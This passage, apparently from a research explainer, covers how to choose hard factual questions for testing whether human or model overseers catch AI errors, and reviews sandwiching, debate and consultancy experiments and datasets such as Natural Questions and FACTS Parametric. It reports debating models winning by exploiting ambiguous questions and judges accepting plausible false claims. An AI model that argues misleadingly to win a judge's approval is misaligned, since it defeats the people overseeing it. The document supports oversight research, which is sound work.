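# Where to find hard factual questions for testing whether overseers catch AI errors

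## What a test of oversight needs from its questions

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. People already face part of this problem when they ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, about drug doses and tax rules. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so someone has to decide which answers to accept. An experimenter can measure how well a person or another model does this by presenting a question with an AI system's answer and asking whether the answer is right. Most of the difficulty is in finding suitable questions.

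### The parts of the test

The *answering model* is the AI system that answers the questions, and the *overseer* is the person or model that judges whether its answers are right. The *answer key* holds the answers that the experimenter treats as true when scoring. In an invented example, the question is "In what year did the town of Halvern switch off its last gas street lamp?" The answering model replies "1931" and adds a sentence about the new power station, but the answer key has 1934. The overseer catches the error by marking the reply as wrong, or misses it by accepting the reply.

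Two rates describe an overseer's performance on a set of questions. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the overseer marks as wrong, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the overseer marks as wrong. Suppose the answering model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong. An overseer who rejects 45 of the 60 wrong answers and 21 of the 140 right ones has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. This overseer's verdicts are correct 82% of the time, but that figure doesn't show either rate. Someone who accepted every answer unread would be correct 70% of the time with a detection rate of zero.

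This simple arrangement is close to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer in practice is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Many experiments add structure. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and replies to a judge's questions. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. The judge is an overseer in both, so these experiments are also relevant to choosing test questions.

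A judge can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticize most earlier work for testing whether judges made the right yes-or-no decision, but rarely whether they had found the actual fault. This distinction matters a lot for a page of medical reasoning, but hardly at all when the answer is just a year.

### Five requirements, and how they conflict

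Questions for such a test have to meet five conditions:

- The experimenter knows the answer, with enough confidence to score against it.
- The answering model gets the question wrong often enough to give the overseer something to catch.
- The overseer cannot answer the question unaided or look the answer up at once.
- Neither the answering model nor an overseer that is itself a model has seen the question and its answer before.
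- The question resembles those for which somebody would want oversight in earnest.

Any one of these requirements is easy to meet alone, but the need for a reliable answer key makes the others harder to meet. An answer that the experimenter can be sure of usually comes from a document or an expert. If the document is on the open web, an overseer with a search engine may find it within a minute, and the answering model may have been trained on it. Having an expert write new questions from specialist knowledge avoids some of these problems, but each question costs much more.

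Selecting for the answering model's errors creates a different problem. A question with a faulty answer key looks like one the model got wrong, and an ambiguous question often does too, so an experimenter who keeps only the apparent errors collects bad questions along with hard ones. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) read through debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve of these concerned TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of the twelve, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side had won by choosing a convenient reading. The sample is tiny and includes only failures, so it can't show how common ambiguous questions are in the whole dataset, but it suggests that badly written questions cause some of the apparent failures of oversight.

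Too few errors also make a test less useful, because the detection rate becomes imprecise. If the answering model gets 4% of 200 questions wrong, the overseer has eight errors to catch. Catching six of them gives a detection rate of 75%, the same as catching 45 out of 60 in the example above, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97% instead of about 62% to 85%. A question set that produced enough errors with one generation of models can produce too few as later models improve. The obvious remedy is to use harder questions, but fewer people can supply trustworthy answers to them.

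The test needs a *knowledge gap*, a difference between what the answering model or the experimenter knows about a question and what the overseer knows. If the gap is too narrow, the overseer simply answers the question and compares the two answers. But making the questions as hard as possible for the overseer would make the gap too wide, and the overseer would guess because it had nothing to reason from.

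Realism conflicts with nearly every other requirement on the list. Oversight matters most for questions that nobody has answered yet or that specialists disagree about, and those questions have no answer key. Any question with one short, checkable answer is simpler than these cases. Experimenters have to accept some simplification, and it makes sense for them to state which kind.

### Sandwiching

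An experimenter can obtain answers that the overseer lacks by using two groups of people. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed *sandwiching*, which means choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group and less capable than another, then finding ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. Her running example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model was trained on a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Laypeople would try to get good advice from it, and clinicians could judge whether they had succeeded. The method works only while some people remain better than the model at the task, a limit that Cotra discusses in an appendix.

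Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental procedure. In its full form, non-experts prompt or train the model until they believe it does the task reliably, without any help from experts, not even written material. Only then do experts examine the result, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because with a sufficiently advanced system there would be no experts to consult afterwards.

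Their own experiment relaxed this in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Using an answer key made the experiment much cheaper, but it meant finding question sets with reliable keys instead of recruiting experts. Most later work has had to do the same.

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and then another 100 without it. They could question the assistant freely and restart the conversation when they suspected it was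 defending an earlier mistake. After each question they learned the correct answer, which they would not be told in a true test of oversight.

| Accuracy in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
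| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the model did better than either the participants or the model alone, but worse than experts, which is consistent with the sandwiching design. The numbers are out of date because the model is from 2022, but the study's details are still useful for choosing questions.

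The participant averages cover four people per task because the researchers excluded one from each group. Without any help, the excluded person on MMLU had scored 84% against 57% for the others, and the one on QuALITY 89% against 49%. Both had also beaten the model's best result, so for them the questions contained no knowledge gap. Difficulty therefore depends on both the question and the overseer, and an experimenter has to measure it by having the overseers answer without help. Bowman and colleagues concede that excluding these two people introduced a selection effect, since it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help adds nothing.

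When the participants' combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 88% of QuALITY questions and 81% of MMLU questions. In some transcripts, participants accepted a false but plausible claim because they knew little about the field and had few ways to check it. A test of oversight should count these failures. The experiment did not count them directly, because participants chose among four options after a free conversation, which measures accuracy but not how often they detected false claims.

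### Hiding the text or exceeding the overseer's knowledge

The two tasks created their knowledge gaps in different ways. In timed QuALITY, participants lacked the time to read a text that the model was given, while in MMLU they lacked specialist knowledge. Later experiments often hide the passage from the judge altogether instead of limiting reading time.

Withholding a text lets the experimenter control the size of the knowledge gap, work without specialists, and settle disputes by reading the passage. For the dataset in *QuALITY* (Pang et al., 2021), validators checked the questions without a time limit and earned a bonus when they agreed with the majority. They also said whether exactly one option was best and how much of the text a reader needed to choose it. They rated 81.3% of the questions in the harder part of the dataset as needing at least a long paragraph or two, against 73.9%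 in the easier part.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most useful comparison of the two kinds of gap. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question two answer choices. In three tasks, the debaters or consultant saw an article that the judge did not. Five "closed" tasks had no article, so any gap came from differences in knowledge or reasoning. These included MMLU and GPQA, the latter a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. The ninth task involved images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged.

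Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-article and closed tasks when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Results were more mixed against a more demanding baseline, a judge who answers alone. On the hidden-article tasks, debate raised the accuracy of every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the arguments, and point out that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters.

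An experimenter who tested only on hidden articles would thus have formed a more favorable view of debate. This seems to be because a judge who lacks a document mainly needs someone to quote it. The debaters could do that, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. Kenton and colleagues note that in earlier work by Khan and colleagues on QuALITY, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. They doubt that human overseers of very capable systems would have a tool for verifying quotations. In their own experiment, every judge did best when it could read the article.

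Hiding a text may also fail to create a knowledge gap. One of the three hidden-article tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a judge model can probably recall many of the facts without the article.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call missing information a poor proxy for missing capability. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that success under artificially limited information may not carry over to real problems. Jiang and Chen's team tested judges on GPQA and two other expert-level sets, focusing on questions where two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. Judges were 49.2% accurate after standard debate, roughly the same as guessing between the two answers, and 62.1% accurate after a procedure in which the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could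 change their minds. The second result assumes that the models argue in good faith. Selecting questions on which models disagree is more widely useful, because it guarantees one wrong answer per question without anyone having to invent it.

The distinction is less clear for questions of fact than these criticisms suggest. An overseer who does not know when Halvern switched off its last lamp also lacks a document, and finding it would close the gap. The difference is that the answering model in a hidden-passage test reads the answer in the passage, whereas a model answering from memory can misremember and has no passage to quote in its defence. Answering from memory is much closer to what happens when a person asks a chatbot a factual question, which favours using questions beyond the overseer's knowledge for the main test. Hidden passages remain a good choice for trying out the procedure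 cheaply.

Kenton and colleagues also examined the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would itself have given. Because there were only two answers to choose from, the judge's accuracy when the consultant chose wrongly is the rate at which the judge caught its errors. This rate was low, and much lower than in the corresponding form of debate, although judges in debate were somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly. Judges also missed more of these natural errors than of the wrong answers assigned by the experimenters, perhaps because a model's own mistakes fall on harder questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro made few such errors. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the closed ones, which leaves roughly 46 and 102 errors respectively.

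### Do these question sets measure oversight at all?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues argue that the usual datasets for oversight research measure general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each supposed safety benchmark. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, and the ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They conclude that GPQA and QuALITY offer little information beyond general capability, and that methods developed on them tend to be capability research presented as safety research.

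The measurement is sound within its limits, and it undercuts any laboratory's claim that a higher GPQA score is progress in oversight. But the correlation used scores for how well each model answers the questions, and no model in that analysis judged another's answers. In a test of oversight, the answering model's accuracy determines how many errors there are to catch, and the test measures how many of them the overseer catches and how often it raises false alarms. Stronger models' higher scores on these question sets are even useful, because the difference in scores provides the knowledge gap between the answering model and the overseer. Recchia and colleagues recommend using models that do poorly on a dataset to judge those that do well.

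The objection still partly applies to the overseer. Kenton and colleagues found that how well their judges performed roughly tracked the judges' general capabilities. Replacing an overseer with a stronger model will therefore tend to raise the detection rate even if the oversight method is no better. To measure the method's effect, an experimenter has to keep the overseer and the answers fixed and compare the verdicts with and without the help being tested.

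## Taking questions from search and chat logs

People who type a question into a search engine usually want the answer and do not have it. Test builders have used query logs for more than a decade for this reason. Questions written for a test tend to be different. For SQuAD, an early reading dataset, annotators looked at a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that it answered. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) points out that many of these questions lack context without the paragraph.

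Logged queries are also close to the questions people would actually want overseen. But a log contains no answers, and some of its questions can't be answered. Anyone building a test from a log has to add an answer key and then find out how hard the questions are.

### Natural Questions and MS MARCO

Tom Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Google released Natural Questions in 2019, with about 323,000 queries from Google's search engine. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public work tracker for Wikipedia's developers, lists the main selection rules. Each query had to come from more than one user, contain at least eight words, and fit one of several further patterns. Annotators then saw each query beside a Wikipedia page. According to *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019), they marked a passage that answered the question and, where possible, the few words in it that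 gave the answer. They left both fields empty if the page held no answer. Many later studies use NQ-Open, a version that keeps the questions and short answers but drops the link to a particular passage.

These questions were very hard for language models at first. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, answered 4.1% of them correctly from memory under exact-match scoring. Always giving the most common answer to a "who" or "where" question would have scored 1.0%. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) reported 42.2% on NQ-Open for a system that first looked up passages in Wikipedia, which made its task much easier than GPT-2's.

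Questions of this type are now easy for strong models. The clearest evidence comes from WikiWebFacts, a newer Russian set that the Alice AI Team at Yandex built from encyclopedia articles and Yandex search queries (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). The team's open model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, answers 86.5% of the questions correctly without search. The team concedes that scores tend to saturate for the strongest models. Natural Questions covers similar ground, since its facts were recorded in Wikipedia and popular enough for several people to ask about them. Its answers have also been public since 2019. A current model probably makes few real errors on it, in which case many of the apparent errors would come from faults in the answer key.

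*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger collection from Microsoft, with 1,010,916 anonymized questions from the logs of its search engine, Bing. A classifier trained on human labels removed searches that were not questions, such as attempts to reach a particular website. Bing then retrieved documents for each question, and software extracted about ten passages from them. Human editors read the passages, marked the useful ones and wrote an answer, or marked the question as unanswerable from those passages.

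The editors had to take their answers strictly from the passages, so an MS MARCO answer fairly summarizes what Bing returned at the time but isn't reliable enough for an answer key. If all ten passages contained the same mistake, the answer did too. Bajaj and colleagues found that editors sometimes struggled with questions from fields they did not know. The answers are hard to recheck today because roughly 300,000 of the source documents had already dropped out of Bing's index when the team went back for them, and many others had probably changed.

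Most of the questions also don't suit a test with short answers. By the team's automatic classification, 53% ask for a description, 26% for a number, and 21% for a person, place or other entity. One user asked, "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme, and the answer depends on whether the person is a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. An overseer could usefully argue with a chatbot about that, but nobody could write an answer key for it without knowing who had asked.

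### Ambiguity, false assumptions and changing answers

People leave a lot out of search queries because they expect ten links to choose from. Bajaj and colleagues give the example "barack obama age". The missing words do no harm there, but they cause problems when a question has two good answers and the answer key has only one.

Min and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 14,042 NQ-Open questions to carefully selected crowd workers, who searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. For the development and test questions, two workers searched separately and a third reviewed their findings. More than half of these questions had multiple answers. One was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

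Min and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100 questions by the source of the ambiguity, and some questions had more than one:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | A couple in a television series marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7 |
| Which property | 27% | A season has 25 episodes, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III both played American football |
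| What type of answer | 16% | "Who sings" a song could mean the group or its lead singer |
| What time | 13% | The "new" season of a series depends on the year |
| Several questions in one | 3% | A query asks for both a prime minister and a viceroy |

Annotators often disagreed on the original questions. Each question in the NQ-Open test data has five sets of annotations, and Min and colleagues report that the average agreement between two annotators was 49.2%. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity. Actual agreement is somewhat higher, because the figure comes from comparing strings of text, so two spellings of one name count as a disagreement.

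Ambiguous questions distort a test of oversight. In the earlier example, the answering model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong. Suppose ten of those 60 answers are right under a reading that the answer key ignores. A perfect overseer would accept those ten, so the experimenter would record a detection rate of only 83%.

Hard questions appear more likely to have several answers. Min and colleagues found several answers for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. They think the difference is likely due to the way NQ-Open's test set was built, which over-represented difficult questions.

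*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that a reader can detect from the wording alone, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. A model that screens questions by their wording can easily remove the first kind, but it would miss the Harry Potter question, which seems clear until someone reads the article. Finding the second kind requires researching each question, and even then nobody can be sure of having found every reading.

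*AmbigQA* rewrites an ambiguous question with as few changes as possible until only one answer fits. "When did the film come out in cinemas?", for example, has a single answer. For questions whose answers depend on when they are asked, the workers named a particular season or event, going back at most three events from January 2018. Rewriting preserves what the user wanted to know and makes the answer key unambiguous, but it also produces a new question. An experimenter who chose the original wording because the answering model failed it has to test the model again on the new wording.

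Even a question with a fixed date can get a wrong answer key if the evidence comes from another year. *AmbigQA* raised this problem, and *The Power of Noise* (2024) describes a later attempt to deal with it. Its experiments used NQ-Open with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which could lack answers that annotators had found in other versions of the pages, so the researchers added the original pages to the collection. The old answers can then be found again, but a model trained on newer text may still give a newer answer and be marked wrong.

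False assumptions are harder to handle. Some search questions contain them because people search for things they don't know much about. For example, a user might ask why the council in the invented town of Halvern banned gas lamps in 1931. If there was never a ban, the right response is to say so. Neither of the older datasets gives an experimenter a good way to pick out such questions, because annotators who found no answer left a blank or chose "unanswerable" whether the premise was false or the passages merely omitted the fact.

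These questions would be valuable in a test of oversight because an answering model that invents a reason for the ban makes a natural error, which an overseer who knows nothing about Halvern could easily miss. The experimenter has to note the false premise in the answer key and count an answer as wrong if it accepts the premise. Checking that something never happened also takes longer than checking a date.

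### How FACTS Parametric selects hard questions

The most developed recent attempt to get hard questions out of user traffic is FACTS Parametric, one of four benchmarks that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Most of the team work at Google. "Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned, and the models answer closed-book, which means from memory without search or documents. The team proceeded as follows:

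1. They collected questions that reflected the interest of many users. This favours popular topics, which are easier, so they deliberately took the least frequent topics among those that qualified. They do not name the log or other source.
2. Language models filtered the questions. Each had to ask for a single fact with one short, unambiguous answer that was more than a yes or no. The fact also had to be permanent or tied to a date in the question.
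3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with the help of a search tool. These were *silver labels*, provisional answers that no person had yet checked. The team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the label.
4. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered closed-book. The team kept only the questions that all five got wrong, judged against the silver labels.
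5. Three human annotators independently checked every remaining question and answer. They could use the whole web, and they had to supply a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. They rejected an answer if reliable sources contradicted it or the matter was in dispute.
6. Where a small correction would rescue a question, an annotator proposed it and a new annotator made the final decision.

The resulting set has 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private. One is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Another is "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas), so the pipeline evidently did not turn terse queries into sentences. The answer key gives 206 °C as the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, and accepts anything from 203 to 206.

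A fourth example shows how hard the filters are to apply. The query is "cristian mijares record" and the answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer and the question has no date, so the answer will be wrong if he fights again.

The order of the steps could also have let through a few questions that a model had answered correctly. The filter checked the five models' answers against the silver labels, and annotators corrected some of the questions and answers afterwards. If a silver label was wrong and one of the open models gave the true answer, the filter would have marked that answer wrong, and the question would have stayed in the set after an annotator corrected the label. Cheng and colleagues do not describe running the filter again after the corrections.

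Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the paper, with 76.4% correct, while GPT-5 scored 55.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors there are to catch, because a model can also decline to answer. The table below therefore shows what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals from 100%. This remainder includes a few responses that the grader could not classify. The last column is based on the assumption that the public half is as hard as the whole.

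| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Errors in 1,052 public questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | about 230 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 7.9% | 33.5% | about 350 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 30.9% | about 330 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 55.4% | about 580 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | about 170 |

GPT-5 mini has by far the lowest accuracy in the table, but it also made the fewest errors for an overseer to find, because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. An experimenter could instruct the model to answer every question. That would produce more errors, but some would be guesses the model would not otherwise have made, so they would be less like the errors an overseer sees in normal use.

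Scores have risen since then. In March 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on FACTS Parametric with 78.93%. If the model answered every question, it would have made about 220 errors in the public half, still plenty for measuring a detection rate precisely.

For an outside experimenter, two restrictions matter more than the number of errors. First, Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, was to own the private questions and run the official tests, according to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the benchmarks that December. Anyone else has only the public half, which newer models may have seen in training. Second, every answer is in Wikipedia by design, so an overseer with a search engine can look up most of them immediately. FACTS Parametric therefore suits overseers who work without search.

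### Does an answer key from Gemini favour Gemini?

Google's Gemini wrote the provisional answers, which could have helped Google's models take the top two places in a few ways. If a mistake in a provisional answer survived the human check, a related model that shared the mistake would gain a point and a rival with the true answer would lose one. On an ambiguous question, Gemini's interpretation became the standard. Gemini also affected which questions were included, since a question it could not answer from a Wikipedia page never reached the later steps.

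Cheng and colleagues do not test for this bias, but parts of their design reduce it. The instructions told annotators to judge each answer by what they could find on the web, not just by the page that came with it. The filtering models were separate from the proprietary models in the main evaluation, so the team did not select questions because one of those proprietary models had failed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final answers. The team compared its grading with that of a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4 and found the same rankings. This is reassuring about the grading, but all the graders used the same answer key, so the comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the key.

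The annotators saw Gemini's answer before they looked for evidence, which weakens the human check. Someone given a plausible answer and a page that supports it has little reason to look for a second reading. The paper does not report how many silver labels the annotators rejected or corrected, which would help show how independent they were.

Any bias is probably too small to explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead. It finished 17.8 points, or about 375 questions, ahead of Grok 4, the best model from another company. Mistakes in the labels could account for that whole gap only if more than one label in six were wrong and Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake each time. Bias could plausibly explain a good part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Grok 4, which was 4.6 points, or about 97 questions. Being a Gemini model was clearly not enough to do well, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.7%. Without search,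 Gemini 2.5 Pro itself failed to correctly answer more than a third of the questions it had labelled with search.

That last result also shows why silver labels are useful. A model with search can supply answers that it can't recall from memory, which gives the experimenter a knowledge gap at little cost. In a test of oversight, however, an answering model from the same family as the labelling model may repeat an error in the answer key. An overseer who notices the error will then appear to have raised a false alarm. The simplest precaution is to use an answering model from another family, or to have a model from a second family label the questions too and ask people to review the disagreements.

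### Writing new questions from chatbot queries

Yandex's Alice AI Team found that search queries tend to be shorter than requests to a language model and often call for different answers. Chatbot users may want several facts recalled, compared or combined. For a second benchmark, HardMultiQA, the team therefore started from anonymized queries to the Alice AI assistant. Many of these had no clear standard of correctness, so editors used them only as topics for new questions.

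The final question can differ greatly from the user's query. One user asked why capybaras are so large. The editors turned this into a request to rank the capybara, mara, rock cavy and guinea pig from largest to smallest. Another user asked, "Why has the Barsova Gora area been continuously inhabited for 7,000 years?" To answer that, someone would first have to establish that the area has been inhabited that long without a break. The editors instead listed five names, three of which can refer to the same people, and asked for the other two.

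The questions in HardMultiQA are much easier to score and stay near subjects that people bring to a chatbot, but they are no longer the questions people asked. HardMultiQA is therefore stronger on the reliability of its answer key than on realism, and a good result on it would not show that an overseer can judge explanations, such as why capybaras grew large.

Editors tried the questions on Yandex's internal models and on outside models. If every model consistently answered a question correctly, they could make it harder or move it to another aspect of the topic. Other editors then answered the questions independently, and disagreements led to a further review. This check is stricter than the one in FACTS Parametric, where annotators confirmed an answer they had already been given. Experts also reviewed the specialized questions.

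The new questions were considerably harder than those in WikiWebFacts. Yandex's model fell from 86.5% to 67.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from 83.2% to 65.4%. All six models compared fell by 15 to 22 points. These were base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, so their scores are only a rough guide to how often a finished assistant would err. Yandex's model came first, but Yandex wrote the test and tuned it partly against its own models, which is a reason for outside experimenters to be cautious when comparing companies.

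One of the formats resembles a small test of oversight. The model reads a short passage and has to correct any factual error or say that there is none, so the task also tests for false alarms. In one example, a passage about urbech, a paste made from ground nuts and seeds, contains a planted error that lists shells among the ingredients. A human overseer could do the same task unchanged, although the public version is in Russian.

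### Getting access without exposing users

Few people outside search and chatbot companies can build a dataset in any of these ways, and a privacy failure in 2006 helps explain why. That August, AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 customers for researchers. It had replaced account names with numbers, but each number linked all of one person's searches over three months. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Her searches had included local services and people who shared her surname. AOL had by then withdrawn the file, but copies were still circulating.

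Testing oversight requires only separate questions, not a person's search history. Natural Questions includes only queries that several users issued, which gives some protection because such queries are less likely to identify anyone. But this rule also selects for popular facts, which models tend to know. Questions that only one person has asked would often be harder and more useful, but companies have the most reason to withhold them. As a compromise between privacy and difficulty, FACTS Parametric uses the least frequent topics among widely shared interests.

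Google, Microsoft and Yandex hold the logs behind the datasets discussed here, and chatbot companies have their own logs. Wikipedia's operators have a non-commercial log of searches on the site. The Phabricator task is a proposal to report how many of those searches are natural-language questions, not to release them.

Experimenters without a log can use the suggestions that a search engine offers as someone types. These generally reflect what other people have searched for, and anyone can collect them. WebQuestions, a dataset from 2013, took its questions from Google's suggestion service and its answers from Freebase, a public database of facts. In *RuBQ 2.0*, Rybin, Korablinov and colleagues used suggestions to double a Russian dataset to 2,910 questions. Each comes with a formal query to Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, so an experimenter can rerun it to check whether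 the answer has changed. But suggestions lean towards popular subjects, and most would need the same filtering for difficulty as the questions in FACTS Parametric.

Researchy Questions (2024), released by Microsoft researchers, contains roughly 100,000 real Bing queries, chosen because they take research across many sources and have no single short answer. The set is realistic material for studying how people judge a long report, but a poor source for a test that needs an answer key.

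The main public collections of chatbot conversations are LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) and WildChat (2024), each with about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from websites where visitors could try and compare models, and WildChat came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Neither group is typical of chatbot users. Chat logs can also expose more private information than search logs, since people paste in letters, contracts and medical details, and automatic removal can miss some names.

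Both collections include the models' replies, so they contain errors that models made in real conversations. But the models are now years old, and nobody has marked which replies are wrong. An experimenter can extract the factual questions, ask a current model to answer them, and write an answer key. The experimenter will have to discard most conversations because the users ask for code, stories or advice.

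## Making questions from pretraining corpora and other documents

Documents supply answers, which query logs lack, but someone has to write the questions. Language models learn most of their facts in *pretraining*, when they learn to predict the text of a huge collection of documents called a corpus. If an experimenter picks an obscure fact from the kind of document used in pretraining, the answering model has had a chance to learn it but may not remember it, and the document provides a source for the answer key.

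This approach doesn't require access to a company's logs, and models can now do most of the writing. But nobody actually asked these questions, so they tend to be less realistic than logged ones.

### From document to question

Suppose a local history site has this passage about the invented town of Halvern: "The power station opened in 1932. Two years later the last gas lamp went out." Turning it into a test question takes five steps:

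1. *Sample documents.* Wikipedia is a common choice because model developers are likely to include it in pretraining. Random pages are mostly about obscure subjects, so an experimenter may want to balance them by topic.
2. *Extract a fact.* It needs a short answer that will not change and that nobody could guess from the context. The year 1934 qualifies, but the fact that electric lamps replaced the gas ones does not.
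3. *Estimate how often the fact occurs.* The fewer documents connect Halvern's gas lamps with 1934, the more likely a model is to get the year wrong.
4. *Write a self-contained question.* "When did the last lamp go out?" makes sense only beside the passage, so the question has to name the town and the kind of lamp.
5. *Check that the document supports exactly one answer.* The passage implies 1934 without stating it, so a second reader should do the sum. If the town hall kept a decorative gas lamp until 1951, the question has to specify street lamps.

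Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, automated a similar procedure to build a dataset called WikiProfile. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and recorded how often people visited each one as a measure of its popularity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out names, dates and places for which the preceding text allowed only one possibility. For each of 5,000 such facts, the model wrote and refined several questions and checked them with Google Search. If any question had several answers or needed clarification, the team dropped the whole fact. About 2,200 facts survived, and a manual check removed fewer than 2% of those.

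### Why models get rare facts wrong

A *long-tail fact* is one that appears in few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how this rarity affects a model's accuracy. For questions from Natural Questions and from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

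Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did significantly worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

Human annotators showed the opposite pattern. When given the background text, they were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because those questions are simpler and the articles shorter. So someone writing an answer key may find it easy to look up a fact in the source text even when a model struggles to recall it.

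PopQA, a dataset that Mallen and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), uses a subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, in place of document counts. They found that subjects in datasets such as Natural Questions are mostly popular, so they sampled facts at random from Wikidata and turned them into questions with fixed templates. The facts cover 16 types of relationship, such as a person's occupation. Kandpal and colleagues note that PopQA also showed a strong relationship between popularity and model accuracy.

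Templates make questions easy to produce and to sort by popularity, but they limit the set to a few kinds of fact. Page views measure interest in the subject rather than in the particular fact, and a famous person's page can contain details that hardly any other document repeats.

### The argument from facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare, arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from other facts. The argument uses the *singleton rate*, which is the number of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of times any of them is stated. Suppose ten sentences in a corpus give someone's birthday. Six give Einstein's, two give a local politician's, and the other two each give the birthday of a person mentioned nowhere else. The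 singleton rate is 20%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model's error rate satisfies this inequality:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

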